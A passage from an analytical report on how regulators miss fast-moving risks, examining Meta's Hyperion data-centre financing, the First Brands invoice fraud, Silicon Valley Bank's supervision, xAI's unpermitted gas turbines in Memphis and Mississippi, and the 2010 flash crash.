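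Van Nieuwerburgh argues that structures like this "obscure contingent obligations", meaning payments that fall due only if something happens. In his March draft, he explains that Meta will either renew its leases and pay more rent or leave, in which case the guarantee applies, yet neither obligation appears on its balance sheet today. He calls it certain that one of the two will materialise. This is slightly overstated, because Meta would owe nothing on the guarantee if it left and the campus had kept its value. He also cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the largest data-centre companies have $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which is not yet on their balance sheets.

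The bonds yield 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the difference will add more than $5 billion in interest over the bonds' life, which Meta will pay through its rent. He thinks Meta accepts this cost to protect its credit rating and a share price that reflects investors' view of it as a software company with few heavy assets.

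In Meta's defence, every number in the table comes from its own report, and the notes give the size of the guarantee, the length of the leases and the reasoning behind the accounting. The structure also attracts investors who want steady long-term income. Van Nieuwerburgh agrees that it draws on larger pools of capital and may spread the funding more widely, and he says it would be premature to call the buildout a threat to the financial system.

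The disclosure argument is strong for Meta's shareholders but weaker for an official trying to add up what all the companies owe, because each company describes its guarantees in its own words and the bonds are spread among many investors. The claim about spreading risk is less convincing. Meta would be most likely to leave Hyperion if demand for AI computing collapsed. The campus would then be worth little, so the guarantee would return much of the loss to Meta at the worst moment.

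In a $6.3 billion deal in September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy, until early 2032, any data-centre capacity that the cloud-computing company CoreWeave fails to sell. According to an analysis from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, such support from suppliers is among the least transparent parts of AI lending, and nobody can measure it reliably.

Monthly filings would probably not help Meta's readers understand Hyperion better. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the greatest possible loss rose from $45.95 billion to $45.99 billion, and the notes explained it in the same way. As with Nvidia's missing exports, the problem is the rule for recording the activity. This is therefore mainly a classification gap, although anyone who has to work through the notes also faces a legibility gap.

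But less frequent filing would do some harm, because investors could learn of new deals later. The same quarterly report disclosed that Meta had signed about $24 billion of new infrastructure contracts in April, after the quarter ended. Under half-yearly reporting, investors might not have read about them until August. Meta has also announced a deal in Texas with the investment firm BlackRock that repeats the Hyperion structure, with $12.5 billion of debt and a guarantee of about $13 billion.

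The Hyperion deal took a large team to put together. Meta's announcement lists an investment bank, four law firms, an engineering firm, an insurance broker and a consultancy. If AI systems could draft the contracts for such a deal in hours, an automated firm might set up hundreds of financing vehicles, and someone would have to judge separately who controlled each one.

### Borrowing against invoices

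Anyone can find Hyperion's obligations in the notes. Lenders to First Brands, an American maker of car parts such as filters, brakes and wiper blades, had far less reliable information. The company filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 after three decades of growth. It was private, so it published no accounts, though it shared some with its lenders.

First Brands raised much of its money by selling invoices, a common and legal practice called factoring. Suppose a parts maker delivers $1 million of brake pads to a retailer that has 90 days to pay. The maker can immediately sell the invoice to a finance company for $970,000. The $30,000 discount is equivalent to annual interest of about 12.5%, but if the sale is genuine, no loan appears in the accounts. Cash replaces the invoice among the maker's assets, and the company looks less indebted than one that had borrowed the same sum from a bank.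 The maker still depends on this funding, because it must keep selling new invoices to replace the money.

Supply-chain finance has a similar effect on the purchasing side of the business. A bank pays the company's suppliers promptly and the company repays the bank months later, but it can often record the debt as an ordinary unpaid bill. Since 2023, American accounting rules have required companies that use these programmes to disclose the amount outstanding in the notes to their accounts.

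Invoice sales can also be used for fraud. If the parts maker sells the same $1 million invoice to two finance companies, it raises $1.94 million. When the retailer pays, the maker has $1 million and owes $2 million, so it needs another $1 million. It can raise this, and pay both finance companies on schedule, by selling more false invoices at the same 3% discount every 90 days. The shortfall then grows by about 13% a year and takes almost six years to double.

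They would notice nothing because in many such deals the seller collects the customers' payments and passes them on. First Brands did this for a fund managed by the investment bank Jefferies, which had about $715 million invested in invoices owed by Walmart, AutoZone and other large retailers. The fund received its payments on time until mid-September 2025, two weeks before the bankruptcy. The retailers were also financially sound, so the evidence available to the fund supported the loan.

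First Brands also borrowed through special-purpose vehicles, using its stock of parts as security. Investors in its roughly $6 billion of ordinary corporate loans could not easily see how much it had raised elsewhere. In total it owed about $11 billion, according to *WHO REALLY KILLED FIRST BRANDS Pt 5* (Parlato, 2026). Its 2024 accounts had passed an audit. An auditor can ask customers to confirm the invoices a company still holds, but sold invoices are no longer among its assets, so checking the remaining ones would not necessarily reveal that an invoice had been sold twice.

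Investors in those corporate loans were the first to act on their doubts. When First Brands tried to refinance about $6 billion of debt in the summer of 2025, some asked for an independent check on its earnings. Jefferies, which was arranging the deal, paused it in August. Less than two months later the company was bankrupt. Its first court filings disclosed an investigation into whether it had sold invoices more than once, and Raistone, a firm that arranged some of the sales, told the court that as much as $2.3 billion was unaccounted for.

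Prosecutors in Manhattan charged the founder, Patrick James, in January 2026. They allege that he obtained billions of dollars in loans through deception between 2018 and 2025, among other methods by inventing and inflating invoices and pledging the same assets to more than one lender (Parlato, 2026, *Who Really Killed First Brands?*). James denies wrongdoing. Two other executives have since confessed to fraud, but Parlato is sceptical of a case that relies on cooperating witnesses and asks whether James directed the fraud or merely owned the company. The company's new chief executive gave further testimony about the alleged fraud to the bankruptcy court in July (Wells, 2026, *NEW FIRST BRANDS CEO DETAILS ALLEGED FRAUD IN BANKRUPTCY COURT*).

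Public accounts of any frequency would have helped a little, because investors could have compared First Brands' reported sales with the amounts it was raising and asked questions sooner. But more frequent accounts would not have exposed the false invoices. Finance companies that buy invoices receive data on each one, often as soon as the seller issues it, far sooner than under any schedule the SEC has considered. If the allegations are right, the detailed records that First Brands promptly sent these companies were false for years.

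Two routine checks would have been more useful. A buyer of First Brands' invoices could have asked Walmart whether it owed the money, though finance companies often avoid this because sellers don't want their customers bothered. Or all the buyers could have recorded their purchases in one register, so that a second sale of the same invoice would have shown up at once. American lenders record their claims on a borrower's assets in public state registries, but the entries usually describe whole categories, such as "all accounts receivable", rather than individual invoices. An invoice register would be much easier to build where the tax authority numbers every invoice, as Brazil's does.

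## Silicon Valley Bank: a supervised firm that outgrew its supervision

Unlike the lenders to First Brands, the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had mostly accurate records and the power to order changes. They found many of its problems, but SVB failed in March 2023, before they had finished the document that would have committed it to fixing them.

SVB was a Californian bank for technology start-ups and their investors. It had thousands of employees and its failure had nothing to do with AI, but few closely watched firms have grown so quickly. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), its main federal supervisor, later released much of the confidential record. Fed staff reviewed the case in seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they had the benefit of hindsight. The Fed's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), published a second account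 that September.

### The bank's growth and its supervision

During the venture capital boom of 2020 and 2021, start-ups raised large sums and deposited them at SVB, which put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. Its assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% at 19 similar banks, according to GAO's *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023). The dates and sums below come mainly from the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

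| Date | SVB's assets | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | $50 billion | A regional-bank team is in charge. In July 2018 the Fed raises the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion |
| End of 2019 | Almost $70 billion | Examiners rate the bank satisfactory and its liquidity strong |
| End of 2020 | $113 billion | The Fed has cancelled five examinations during the pandemic |
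| June 2021 | $161 billion | Average assets over four quarters pass $100 billion, which makes SVB a large bank |
| End of 2021 | $209 billion | Examiners have issued six findings on liquidity, and the Fed has postponed new ratings |
| August 2022 | $211 billion | First downgrade. The large-bank team is fully staffed |
| End of 2022 | $209 billion | A second downgrade and an enforcement document are in preparation |
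| 10 March 2023 | | The state regulator closes the bank, with 31 findings still open |

The Fed spent less time supervising SVB during much of this growth. Examiners spent 7,919 hours on the bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020. Even that was more than the Fed's planning model recommended. The model was designed for much smaller banks. It allowed thousands of hours a year for credit risk but only 50 for liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash on demand.

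The handover to the large-bank team was slow. The Federal Reserve dates it to February 2021 and the inspector general to June, but either way, the regional team finished its annual ratings first. The San Francisco Fed, which supervised SVB, asked for 12 more staff in March 2021 and had them all approved by June. The team was not fully staffed until August 2022, and SVB added about $50 billion of assets in the meantime. Supervision hours rose to 24,719 in 2022.

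The run took two days. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise more than $2 billion from investors. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits. Overnight, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bank told supervisors it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

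By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. Many of them also had the same investors and followed the same social media. SVB had made too few arrangements to borrow against its bonds in an emergency. Supervisors could do very little by then, and their chance to prevent the failure had come in the previous two years.

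### From data to enforcement

When interest rates rise, older bonds that pay less lose value. A bank that intends to hold its bonds until they mature can keep them on its balance sheet at cost, but it has to disclose their current market value, as SVB did in its quarterly reports. SVB's unrealised loss on these bonds rose from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, almost as much as its capital of $15.5 billion. The bank would have to take that loss if depositors withdrew their money and forced it to sell the bonds.

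In June 2022 the Fed's own surveillance staff listed SVB's parent company among the institutions with the highest unrealised losses, warned that an outflow of deposits could force such banks to sell at a loss, and put the company on a watch list. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had begun raising their bets against SVB in April. But on 1 March 2023, 23 of 24 outside analysts still rated the shares "buy" or "hold". The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* also mentions a monitoring report from the first half of 2022 that conflicted with the surveillance staff's warning, ranking SVB only a medium risk on unrealised losses.

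In their August 2022 letter to the bank, examiners counted its large holdings of cash and bonds as a strength. They had discussed a full examination of interest-rate risk but postponed it to deal with governance and liquidity first. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* gives the new date as the third quarter of 2023, while the inspector general gives May 2023. Only one of the 31 open findings concerned interest rates. That finding, issued in November 2022, was about the bank's faulty model, which had predicted rising income while income fell. Examiners also planned to downgrade SVB's rating for market risk but did not plan to tell the bank until early 2023.

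The liquidity problems are the clearest example of the delay in supervision. Examiners began work on 16 August 2021 and sent the bank six findings on 2 November. They considered lower ratings that autumn, but the regional team had rated the bank satisfactory as recently as May, and officials wanted more evidence before contradicting that rating. Supervisors downgraded the bank on 17 August 2022 but still rated its liquidity "satisfactory".

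The next step was a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank would have agreed to fix its problems. Drafts had to satisfy the San Francisco Fed, supervisors and lawyers at the Fed's Board in Washington, and the state regulator. Officials also considered whether to wait for upcoming examinations. The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) was still a draft on the day the bank closed. Gathering and writing up the evidence had taken 11 of the 82 weeks between the start of the liquidity examination and the bank's failure.

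SVB therefore mainly illustrates a delay gap, with a smaller legibility gap in the figures that came from the bank's own models. When its liquidity tests showed shortfalls in 2022, managers changed the tests' assumptions, which reduced the bank's calculated cash needs by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to review them the following year.

### How size thresholds fall behind

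Large-bank standards applied only once a bank's average assets over four quarters reached $100 billion. Averaging prevents one unusual quarter from changing which standards apply, but it also delays the stricter standards for a growing bank.

Suppose a bank grows by 25% a quarter and reports assets of $64 billion, $80 billion, $100 billion, $125 billion and $156 billion. Its assets reach the $100 billion threshold in the third quarter, but it qualifies only when its four-quarter average does. That average is $92 billion in the fourth quarter and $115 billion in the fifth, so the bank qualifies two quarters late, with assets 56% above the threshold. A bank growing by 2% a quarter would also qualify two quarters late, but with assets only 4% above the threshold. SVB's experience was close to the first example. Its assets first exceeded $100 billion in December 2020, and it qualified in June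 2021 with $161 billion.

SVB's move to large-bank rules was predictable, since the bank had forecast further growth and was planning an acquisition. But Fed officials did not want to appear to impose those rules early, and no bank had made this transition since Congress created them after the 2008 crisis.

Phase-in periods then added further delay. According to the Federal Reserve, the new liquidity rules applied to SVB from July 2022, a year after it qualified. Stress tests, in which the Fed estimates a bank's losses in an imagined crisis, would have come later still. A bank that qualified by 30 September became subject to them on 1 January of the second calendar year afterwards, which for SVB was 2023. SVB had never undergone a stress test (Congressional Research Service, 2023), and its first would have been in 2024 because the Fed tested banks of its size only in even-numbered years.

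For a firm growing much faster than SVB, fixed waiting periods would cause more delay than averaging. The average covers four quarters, so any firm at four times the threshold in the latest quarter qualifies immediately. A firm that doubled every three months would qualify within two quarters of reaching the threshold, then grow 16-fold during a one-year phase-in. A rule based on growth or forecast size would apply sooner, but it would also cover firms whose growth was about to stop.

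### Rules, supervisors or managers

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* blames the 2018 law that loosened rules for mid-sized banks, the way the Fed applied that law, and a shift in policy that made examiners feel they needed more evidence before acting. Better Markets (2023), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, puts deregulation first among the causes.

Under the old rules, SVB would have faced its first stress test in 2020. It would have been about $8 billion short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023. Because it would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter, the shortfall might have forced it to act. But an extra $14 billion in liquid assets would not have covered the first day's withdrawals. The old rules would also have deducted some bond losses from capital, lowering SVB's main capital ratio from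 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the minimum. They would not have deducted the $15.2 billion loss on bonds that SVB meant to hold to maturity.

The American Action Forum disputes the emphasis on the 2018 law and points to inflation and the Fed's interest-rate increases. Economist Kupiec (2023), a critic of the supervisors, told the Senate that nearly all their recommendations concerned processes and models, even though the bank's quarterly regulatory reports showed its losses. The law firm Davis Polk observes that the inspector general criticizes the supervisory staff more harshly than the Fed's review does, and that it blames looser rules only for the years when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. This difference matters for policy because, Davis Polk argues, weakening banks' procedural protections would be a mistake if excessive concern for due process did not slow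 the examiners.

SVB's managers made the decisions that caused the bank to fail. As rates rose in 2022, they removed hedges that protected it against further rises, because they expected rates to fall. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. One director told supervisors that controls always lag growth. That lag is why a fast-growing bank needs supervision, but it doesn't excuse the supervisors, who had recorded the same weakness since 2018. The evidence for slow supervision is the strongest of the three because it rests on dated letters and ratings, while the effect of different rules can only be estimated.

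### Changes since 2025

Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, has told examiners to focus more on risks that could seriously damage a bank's finances and less on procedures and paperwork. In November 2025 the Fed published principles to that effect and changed its ratings for large banks, so that a company can count as well managed even if one of its three ratings is in the upper "deficient" grade. It also dropped the presumption that such a rating leads to enforcement. SVB's parent had exactly one such rating in August 2022. Bowman also planned to cut the Board's supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

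Supporters expect that examiners who have fewer procedural findings to write will notice a threat like SVB's bond losses sooner. The inspector general's report partly supports this view, finding that the large-bank team concentrated on risk management and missed the bank's worsening finances. But the regional team had earlier relied on the bank's strong financial results and kept rating it satisfactory while its controls fell behind. A fast-growing firm often has excellent results until shortly before it gets into trouble, so weak controls may be the only early warning.

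Michael Barr, who commissioned the Fed's 2023 review, opposed the ratings change. He and other critics fear that fewer examiners, facing a higher bar for action, will intervene even later. GAO has also pushed for tighter supervision. RegReport's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024) describes GAO's finding that the Fed's lack of enforceable rules on governance and risk management may have delayed stronger action against SVB.

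In April 2025 the Federal Reserve also proposed basing part of each bank's capital requirement on the average of its last two annual stress test results, to make the requirement less volatile. If a bank's projected loss of capital rose from 3% to 7% in a year, the calculation would use 5%. Steadier requirements help banks plan, but this is another average that would lag behind a fast-changing firm. A second proposal, in the Federal Register (2025), concerns disclosing the Fed's models and scenarios. Disclosure would help banks understand their results, but they could also more easily arrange their assets to suit the test.

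### How far the case applies to automated firms

We cannot tell from SVB how officials would handle an automated firm. SVB had one main business, a legal duty to report, and a supervisor that had known it for over 20 years. Most automated firms would not be banks and would have no such supervisor. They might also double in size within weeks, while SVB, which tripled in two years, took about 15 months to double.

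Growth also does not explain everything that went wrong. SVB's assets barely changed after the end of 2021, yet supervisors failed to finish their enforcement document in the next 14 months. The case does show that good data and legal powers are not enough if officials need many months to agree on what to do. Sixteen months passed between the liquidity findings and the bank's failure, and a firm that doubled every three months would grow about 40-fold in that time.

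Software that read banks' reports faster would have helped little, because Fed staff had flagged the losses nine months before the run. Automatic triggers might have helped more. American law already requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but SVB's reported capital never fell that low. In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on other warning signs, and by April 2023 they had considered the idea but not adopted it. A trigger based on the market prices of government bonds would be harder to manipulate than one based on a bank's own liquidity model, since SVB's managers could shrink a liquidity shortfall by changing an assumption in theirs.

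## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis: building faster than permits and inspections

Air regulators usually learn about a new power plant when its owner applies for a permit, whereas SVB's supervisors received its figures every quarter. In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and ran it partly on gas turbines for about six months before applying for a permit. People designed and built the plant, so the case shows how fast a determined company can build, but not how an automated firm would behave.

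### From announcement to permit

xAI chose a vacant factory, which saved it from putting up a new building, and says the work took 122 days. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in turbines that burn natural gas. The dates below come mainly from Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center is a legal non-profit that represents opponents of the turbines.

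| Date | At the site | At the Shelby County Health Department |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | The chamber of commerce announces the project, and xAI starts installing turbines soon afterwards | No application |
| 22 July 2024 | Musk announces that xAI has begun training AI models there | No application |
| August 2024 | At least 18 turbines | The department confirms that it has no application on file, and opponents ask it to investigate |
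| January 2025 | Turbines have been running for about six months | xAI applies to run 15 turbines long term |
| April 2025 | 35 turbines | Hundreds of people attend a hearing on the permit |
| 2 July 2025 | 24 turbines | The department grants a permit for 15 |

Training began 47 days after the announcement, and the permit came almost 13 months after it. xAI took about seven months to apply, so the department was responsible for less than half of that time. Even if xAI had applied on the day of the announcement and the department had worked at the same pace, the permit would have arrived around the end of 2024, several months after training began. A company that followed the ordinary procedure would have had to leave its chips idle or find other power.

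The permit required pollution controls by 1 September 2025 and expires on 2 January 2027, according to Belanger (2025) in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. Wittenberg (2025) reports in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* that none of the turbines previously had any controls to limit smog.

### When a turbine counts as temporary

Under the Clean Air Act, a stationary source of pollution, such as a power plant, generally needs a permit before construction starts. A "nonroad engine", such as a portable generator on a building site, doesn't need one if it stays in one place for less than a year. xAI's turbines generated power like a power plant, but many were mounted on trailers.

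xAI at first argued that the turbines were temporary and too small to need permits, and the health department later agreed, according to E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*. Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer for the opponents, replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had already passed (Fortune, 2025).

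The opponents had made their argument in an August 2024 letter to the department, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (Pearson, Adams and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the legal definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine covered by federal standards for new stationary sources. Those standards covered turbines that burn more than 10 million British thermal units (BTU) of fuel an hour, even if they are mounted on a vehicle. Four of xAI's turbines burned about 155 million BTU an hour each. The other 14 probably burned about 25 million each, though the opponents could not confirm the model. If they were right, the turbines did not qualify as nonroad engines, however long they stayed.

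The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) largely supported this reading when it updated the standards in January 2026. EPA (2026) explained that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. It had considered exempting temporary turbines but concluded that this "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all".

The opponents took the rule as confirmation that the Memphis turbines had needed permits. The rule undercuts the department's reasoning, but whether a particular turbine needs a permit also depends on its emissions and on state rules. EPA encouraged states to simplify permits for smaller sources.

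The rule also created a category of temporary turbines, which face lighter monitoring and can stay at one site for up to 24 months. If one stays longer, it loses its temporary status for the whole period, and the owner can't avoid this by swapping it for another temporary turbine (EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026)). An inspector who visits during the first 24 months can't know whether the turbine will stay past the limit.

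### Counting turbines from the air

Neighbours noticed the turbines before they appeared in any public record. For their 2024 letter, Pearson and colleagues counted at least 18 in satellite images and identified the four largest from a photograph taken at the edge of the property. They estimated total capacity at about 100 megawatts, enough for around 50,000 homes. For the smaller turbines, they had to rely on a press report based on a social media user's reading of satellite images.

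By the spring of 2025 the only official count of xAI's turbines was the 15 listed in its permit application. On 9 April the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed the site from a plane and counted 35. Days later Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were running. The center then commissioned thermal images, which show hot exhaust, and on 24 April it reported that more than 30 were operating.

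The center was campaigning against the plant, but anyone can recount turbines in a photograph. The thermal images are good evidence against the mayor's statement, though they show only which turbines were hot during one flight. Opponents had to estimate pollution from manufacturers' figures and assumptions about use, because the images don't show how many hours the turbines ran or how much they emitted. Another study, cited in the center's timeline, used NASA data and found that nitrogen dioxide, which contributes to smog, rose 3% after xAI arrived. A change that small is weak evidence about one plant in a city that also has highways, an airport and other industry.

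The images helped change what happened at the site. In June 2025 the center gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and xAI then removed the turbines its permit did not cover. xAI later said it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines and was running only those the permit allowed (WREG).

The removal also kept Tennessee from settling whether the turbines had needed permits. The opponents appealed the department's decisions in July, and the local air pollution board heard the case on 15 December. After seven hours, it dismissed the appeal as moot because the turbines were already gone.

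### The second site, in Mississippi

On the day the opponents filed their appeal, an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to supply xAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. A company manager had told a Memphis club that "we are copying and pasting what we did" for power at the first site.

That month Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would not need permits. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. According to the NAACP's later lawsuit, xAI installed turbines there between August and December. The public first learned of them in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes how journalists then used a thermal drone to confirm that turbines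 were running without permits.

xAI applied for a permit for 41 turbines on 14 January 2026, and Mississippi approved it on 10 March. At 55 days, this was about a third of the time Shelby County had taken. The opponents called the timeline absurdly short, and they have appealed. Faster decisions would narrow the gap between construction and permits, but they leave less time to check a company's pollution estimates. They also do little good if the company applies five months after it starts installing equipment.

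The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in April, alleging that the companies had installed at least 27 turbines with a total capacity of at least 495 megawatts, which could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In May it asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. In June, residents sued separately over the noise (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*).

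The federal government then took xAI's side. In June the Justice Department intervened in the lawsuit, and the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). In July EPA joined the effort to dismiss the case, six months after publishing the rule that supported the opponents' reading of the law (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). The court refused the government's request on 19 October. The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

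On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), she accepted that the state regulator had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court. She wrote that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

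The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million. A court could find many violations, but a company that has spent billions on chips might still prefer a fine to a delay.

The Southaven turbines mainly illustrate a classification gap. The regulator knew about the plan before the turbines arrived but did not stop them because it had classified them as needing no permit, so quicker reporting would have changed nothing there. In Memphis, the same classification also created a coverage gap, because without a permit the health department had no official record of how many turbines were on the site.

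### How often inspectors visit

Under EPA's guidelines, states should evaluate most major sources of air pollution every two years and many smaller ones every five. These schedules are reasonable for plants that change slowly, but they cover only plants on regulators' lists, so a turbine that officials consider exempt never comes up for a routine inspection.

In a 2025 report, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, counted about 1,800 federal and state workplace safety inspectors for 11.8 million workplaces, or one for every 6,500. Federal inspectors make about 35,000 visits a year. The federation calculated that at that pace they would need 185 years to visit every workplace in their jurisdiction once.

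If the inspectors chose workplaces at random, a given site would have about a 1 in 550 chance of a visit during the 122 days xAI spent building. But they concentrate on dangerous industries and respond to accidents and complaints, so a large construction site is much more likely to be visited. The 1 in 550 figure is a better guide for an ordinary office or warehouse that nobody complains about.

An automated firm could receive even less attention. Federal workplace safety law applies to employers, so it would not cover a company with no employees, and such a company would have no staff to report a problem. The law would still protect contractors who came to repair the company's machines, through their own employers.

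### Tracking data centres from space

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need land, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity, and many people handle the supply. In Memphis, a utility had to plan the grid connection. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federally owned power producer, also had to approve xAI's request for 150 megawatts, which it did in November 2024. The turbines allowed xAI to start months before that approval, but they also made the site easier to spot from the air.

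Epoch AI, which identified Nvidia's missing exports, also keeps a public database of the largest AI data centres. Its researchers combine satellite images with permits, planning documents and company announcements. They estimate how much power a site can use by counting the cooling units and measuring the fans, since nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. They can then estimate the site's computing capacity from its power and the likely type of chip. Images taken over time also show how quickly construction is progressing.

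An official could use the same method to notice a new site within weeks, without waiting for the owner to report it. But the estimates are rough. Cooling units of the same size can differ widely in capacity, so a figure based on images alone can be wrong by a factor of two. The paper records also depend on companies filing them, and in Memphis there was no air permit application for the first seven months. xAI also moved into an old building there, so satellite images would not have shown a new one.

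The database is also incomplete. At its launch in November 2025, it covered about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered, by Epoch's estimate. The rest was in smaller sites, other countries or ordinary cloud data centres that look much the same from above whether or not they run AI.

Even a perfect map of data centres would not show which firms used them. An automated firm that rented computing from a cloud provider could grow a hundredfold without adding a building, turbine or cooling fan of its own.

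## The 2010 flash crash and the database built to record every trade

An inspector could have counted the turbines at xAI's Memphis site, but nobody can follow trading on American financial exchanges by eye, because computer programs place most of the orders and can react within thousandths of a second. On 6 May 2010 such programs took part in the flash crash, when share prices plunged and recovered in about half an hour. At its lowest the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and it soon regained most of that.

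The trading programs followed narrow instructions and did not run companies, so the crash is evidence about speed, not about automated firms. Regulators responded with automatic pauses in trading and a database of every order.

### Thirteen minutes of selling

This account mainly follows the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a joint report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the SEC. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only on a Chicago exchange owned by CME Group. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall.

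Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) notes that the media identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The whole sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts of a similar sale the company had made earlier, partly by hand, took more than five hours.

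The 9% rule was dangerous because trading volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If other traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 60,000, it would sell 5,400, even though no new buyer had arrived.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. In rough outline, they first bought many of the futures contracts and then began to sell them. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

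| Time (Eastern) | Futures | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | Standing orders to buy the E-mini are worth less than half as much as in the morning | The Dow is down about 2.5% |
| 2:32 | The 75,000-contract sale begins | |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell, and the price falls 3% in four minutes | A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 also falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price drops another 1.7% | |
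| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds | Trading continues |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises | Many individual shares keep falling |
| 2:47:54 | The recovery continues | The consulting firm Accenture trades at one cent |
| About 3:00 | | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), told the Senate that in the last drop before the pause, the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

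Separately, many firms trading individual shares had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and their withdrawal left few genuine offers to buy. Some sell orders then met placeholder offers of about a cent, which dealers had posted only because they were required to quote a price. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares such as Accenture, but according to CME Group, orders then went to other venues, where prices kept falling. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

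### Five months to explain half an hour

SEC and CFTC staff published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010). The final report is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

The futures data were easier to get because one exchange had recorded every order and the account behind it. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, each of which kept its own records. Investigators still made some requests through the "electronic blue sheets", a system that replaced blue paper questionnaires in the 1980s. The blue sheets cover completed trades but omit orders that traders changed or cancelled, which are often the best evidence of manipulation.

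To follow one order from a customer through a broker to several exchanges, investigators had to convert the records into a common format and find matching details. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this work as slow and prone to error, and sometimes the records shared no details that could link them. The information existed, so this was mostly a legibility gap, and it caused a long delay.

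### The dispute over causes

The joint report gives the large sale a central role, which CME Group (2010) rejected. It defended the sale as a legitimate hedge and pointed out that the seller made more than half of its trades while the market was rising again. The 75,000 contracts were also only 1.3% of the 5.7 million that CME Group counted as traded that day. The daily share is a weak defence, since the sale's effect depended on how many buyers were left at 2:45. The point about timing is stronger, because the program kept selling after the pause and the price rose anyway, so its sales alone can't explain the fall.

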